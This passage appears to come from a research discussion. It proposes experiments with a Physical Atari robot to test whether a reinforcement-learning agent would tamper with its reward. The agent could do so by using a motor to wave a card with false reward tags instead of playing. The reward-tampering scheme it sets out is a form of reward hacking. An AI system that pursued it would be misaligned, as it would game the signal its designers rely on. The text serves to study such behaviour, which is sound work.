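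The Physical Atari robot would be well suited to distinguishing these possibilities. An experimenter could add a motor that lowers a card with a false pair of reward tags in front of the real ones. If the software counts rewards by the change tag, a card that stays in place produces no new rewards, so the agent would have to keep moving it. Suppose the real change tag shows 15 and the one on the card shows 16. Lowering the card counts as one reward and raising it counts as two, so an agent could earn three rewards per cycle without playing.

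If the agent controlled the motor from the start of training, it would probably learn to wave the card, because it would discover the result through random exploration. That would confirm only that the algorithm increases the number it receives. If the experimenter instead trained the agent without the motor, froze its network and then connected the motor, the agent would have no experience of the card and no particular reason to use it, so ignoring the card would be weak evidence that it valued the game.

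A more informative version would use an agent with a world model. During training, the experimenter would sometimes move the card by hand, so that the model could learn that rewards depend on the tags in the picture, not the events in the game. The agent would also learn to use the motor on an unrelated object. The experimenter would then attach the card to the motor. An agent that waved the card at the first opportunity would have worked out the shortcut from what it had observed. If it kept playing instead, the experimenter would have to check whether its world model had predicted the extra rewards, because an agent that failed to predict them would behave the same as one that predicted them but didn't pursue them.
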